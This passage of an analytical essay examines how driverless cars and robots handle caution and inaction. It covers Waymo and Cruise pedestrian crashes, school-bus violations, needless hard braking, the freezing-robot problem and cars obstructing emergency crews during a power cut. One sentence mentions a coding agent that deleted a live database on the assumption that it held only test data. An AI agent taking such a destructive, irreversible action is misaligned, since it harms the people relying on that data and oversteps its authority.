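According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph when it hit her. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. But the model apparently assumes that the human would also have approached at 17 mph, so it compares only reactions and doesn't address whether a careful person would already have been driving more slowly.

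If the car had been going 15 mph instead of 17 and had braked from the same point just as hard, it would have stopped before it reached the girl. Over a given distance, steady braking reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduced it by 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225.

The table extends this calculation to the human driver, on the assumption that the Waymo began braking the moment she appeared and that both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared. Waymo's two impact speeds then imply that the human begins braking about 0.3 seconds later.

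| Speed when the child appears | Impact speed with the car's reaction | Impact speed with the human's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | About 11 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | About 2 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

These figures are rough, and a slower car would have arrived slightly later, when the girl would have been somewhere else. Still, the Waymo could probably have avoided hitting her by driving 2 mph slower, which adds less than two seconds over 100 metres. An attentive human driver would have had to slow to roughly 10 or 12 mph to avoid her.

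A careful human driver would have had good reason to stay at 15 mph or less until the queue of cars outside the school ended. A zone with a 15 mph limit had ended only about 40 feet earlier, it was drop-off time, other children were nearby, and any car in the queue might have been about to let a child out. However, the speed limit where the Waymo hit the girl was 25 mph. The Waymo was already well below that, and many human drivers would have been going faster. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) also reports that, according to the police, the girl crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

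The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school had "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children around (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). NHTSA later asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones, children and groups of children, in questions that Waymo reproduces in its reply. Axios reports that Waymo says the car performed exactly as planned. If so, the plan included the car's approach speed and relied on a fast reaction, which was not quite fast enough. The simulated agent that met a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck raised the same doubt about whether a car slows down when its view is blocked or only when it detects a person.

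Waymo's cars have also failed to take a precaution that the law requires. When a school bus stops and extends its stop sign, other drivers must stop because children may cross in front of the bus. In late 2025 Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about 19 documented cases in Austin in which its cars had passed stopped school buses. Waymo recalled its software that December. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of the cars to examine whether the earlier recall had solved the problem.

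A car that passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody. A fleet can therefore have a very low injury rate even if its cars repeatedly ignore stopped buses as a warning that a child may be about to appear.

### A safe default that caused harm

After hitting the girl, the Waymo stayed where it was until a remote worker told it to move to the kerb. A car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, moved again after hitting a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver had hit her as she crossed the street and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to almost 8 mph.

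Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after some crashes because a vehicle stopped in traffic is a hazard. Cruise explained in its recall report to NHTSA that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which clearing the lane is usually sensible. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that a camera had the woman's legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified them as part of a person or tracked them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

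A stronger aversion to harming people would not have helped by itself. Even an infinite penalty for dragging someone has no effect on a car that assigns zero probability to a person being underneath it. The coding agent that deleted a live database made a similar mistake when it assumed the data were only for testing.

The car's software didn't allow for enough uncertainty about what had happened in the crash. Suppose that dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until someone has checked. The car should then stay still unless it estimates a more than 99.9% chance that nobody is underneath. If it stays still, it can also pull over a minute later, whereas injuries from dragging someone can't be undone.

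Counterfactual harm, the measure described earlier, would miss the woman's dragging injuries altogether if pulling over counted as the default action.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that the cars would remain stopped after certain crashes. California had already suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi service.

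### Braking for nothing

Braking by default can also hurt people, because the driver behind may not stop in time. In December 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked hard when another vehicle came up quickly behind them. It closed the case in August 2024, after another recall. Among more than 7,600 reported hard-braking events, it found 10 crashes, 4 of which injured someone.

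If those events are typical, about one hard stop in 1,900 leads to an injury. A car designed to treat all injuries as equally bad should therefore brake hard whenever the chance of otherwise injuring a pedestrian is above 1 in 1,900. If a pedestrian's injury is counted as ten times worse than a rear-end crash injury, the threshold falls to 1 in 19,000. At that threshold, the car would make about 19,000 hard stops for each pedestrian injury it prevented, and those stops would cause about ten rear-end crash injuries. A designer can defend that exchange if the pedestrian would probably have died, but not if all the injuries would be bruises. Slowing down gently before the view is blocked avoids much of this dilemma by reducing the need to brake hard.

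It's unclear how often Waymo's cars brake needlessly. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. This could be because the cars have nearly eliminated other kinds of crash but can do little about drivers who follow too closely, though needless braking would also add to the rear-end crashes. The cars still have 48% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would, so any needless braking has not cancelled out the benefit. Measuring it directly would require recording each hard stop and whether anything was in the way.

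### Why a cautious robot freezes

Caution can also stop a machine from moving. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. This form of the inaction trap comes from how the robot predicts people's movements, and it can occur without any penalty in training.

A typical planner predicts each person's path separately, and its predictions become less certain the further ahead they extend. Suppose people in a crowd are three metres apart, and the uncertainty about each person's position grows by 0.3 metres per second in every direction. One second ahead, the predicted clear gap between two people is 3 − 2 × 0.3 = 2.4 metres. Four seconds ahead it is 0.6 metres, and at five seconds it is zero. A robot that needs a path that stays clear for five seconds finds none, so it stops or makes needless detours, even where a person would walk straight through.

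Trautman and Krause argue that even with better predictions of each person, a robot in a dense crowd may find no gap unless people make room, which they usually do for each other. Their method therefore predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together. It starts with a separate range of likely paths for each person and for the robot, then gives little weight to any combination in which two of them come too close at the same moment. The combinations that remain likely are mostly those in which everyone gives way a little. The robot follows its own part of the likeliest combination and recalculates as people move.

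In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2015) tested a later version of the planner in a university cafeteria. At a density of about 0.8 people per square metre, it performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as this one, which expected people to make room.

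A driverless car can't rely on people stepping aside as freely as a cafeteria robot can. If the robot wrongly expects someone to move, it bumps into them, but a car that makes the same mistake may kill them. At walking pace, a car could still rely on people stepping aside, because it can stop within a very short distance if they don't.

Something close to the freezing problem happened in Austin in early 2026, after a mass shooting in a bar on Sixth Street. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles* describes videos of one Waymo stopped in the middle of the street, blocking an ambulance, and another frozen among people on foot. The videos don't show why the cars' planners made those decisions, so the cause may have been something other than the freezing problem. Texas Public Radio (2026) reports that a police officer drove the Waymo blocking the ambulance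 out of the way after a few minutes, and that officials did not think it had significantly hindered the emergency response.

### Stopped cars and emergency crews

Cities have recorded many such obstructions, though they count them differently. Mission Local (2023) published 55 San Francisco fire department reports about Cruise and Waymo cars. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Austin had documented 230 issues of all kinds with self-driving cars by March 2026. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Making the cars stop more readily would help with cars that enter emergency scenes or ignore warnings, but it could also lead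 more cars to block emergency crews.

The best-documented case is a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, which knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives figures that Waymo disclosed. Waymo's 829 cars in the area stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Emergency dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline, most of it on hold. Stopped Waymos impeded three fire department responses and delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes.

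The city says it can't measure the full effect, because its staff were dealing with the emergency and had little time to write reports about the cars. It also can't always separate the disruption caused by the cars from what the power cut would have caused anyway. Waymo's injury figures count only crashes, so they would not include any of these delays. But if a patient dies because a stationary car holds up an ambulance, the car has contributed to an irreversible harm.

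The cars stopped partly because they were requesting remote help. Waymo said in December 2025 that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. It said they had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing and said that a surge in requests had delayed its answers to both the cars and the emergency services.

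Asking a person is often the best choice for one uncertain machine, but it works badly when hundreds of copies meet the same difficulty at once. Suppose 800 cars each ask a question every eight hours, and each answer takes a minute. Two people can just about handle the resulting 100 questions an hour. If a power cut leads each car to ask six times an hour, answering all 4,800 questions an hour takes 80 people. With fewer staff, more and more cars stand in the road waiting for an answer.

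A designer could let the car go ahead after a set time if the junction looks clear, or have it wait outside the traffic lanes. Either rule would reduce obstruction but slightly increase the risk of a collision. Waymo told the hearing that it had adjusted its driving software, trained more hotline staff and begun to rank problems by urgency. Yet its cars caused what KQED, a local public broadcaster, called a "traffic meltdown" during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. A bill in California would now require closer coordination with emergency crews. At the hearing, Waymo would not say how many remote workers it has for each car, so the city can't work out how long the cars would wait for an answer in the next power cut.
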